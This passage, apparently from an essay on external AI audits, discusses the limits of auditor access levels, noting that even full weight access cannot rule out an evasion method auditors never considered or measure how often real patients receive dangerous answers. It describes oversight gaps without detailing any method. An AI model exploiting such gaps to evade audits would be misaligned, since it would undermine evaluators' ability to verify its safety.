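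Even the deepest level of access isn't enough to establish some claims. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-4 couldn't give an absolute guarantee, since someone might use a method of evasion the auditors had never considered. None of the three levels Charnock and colleagues propose includes real customers' conversations, so even an evaluator with full access to the weights couldn't calculate how often patients get a dangerous answer.
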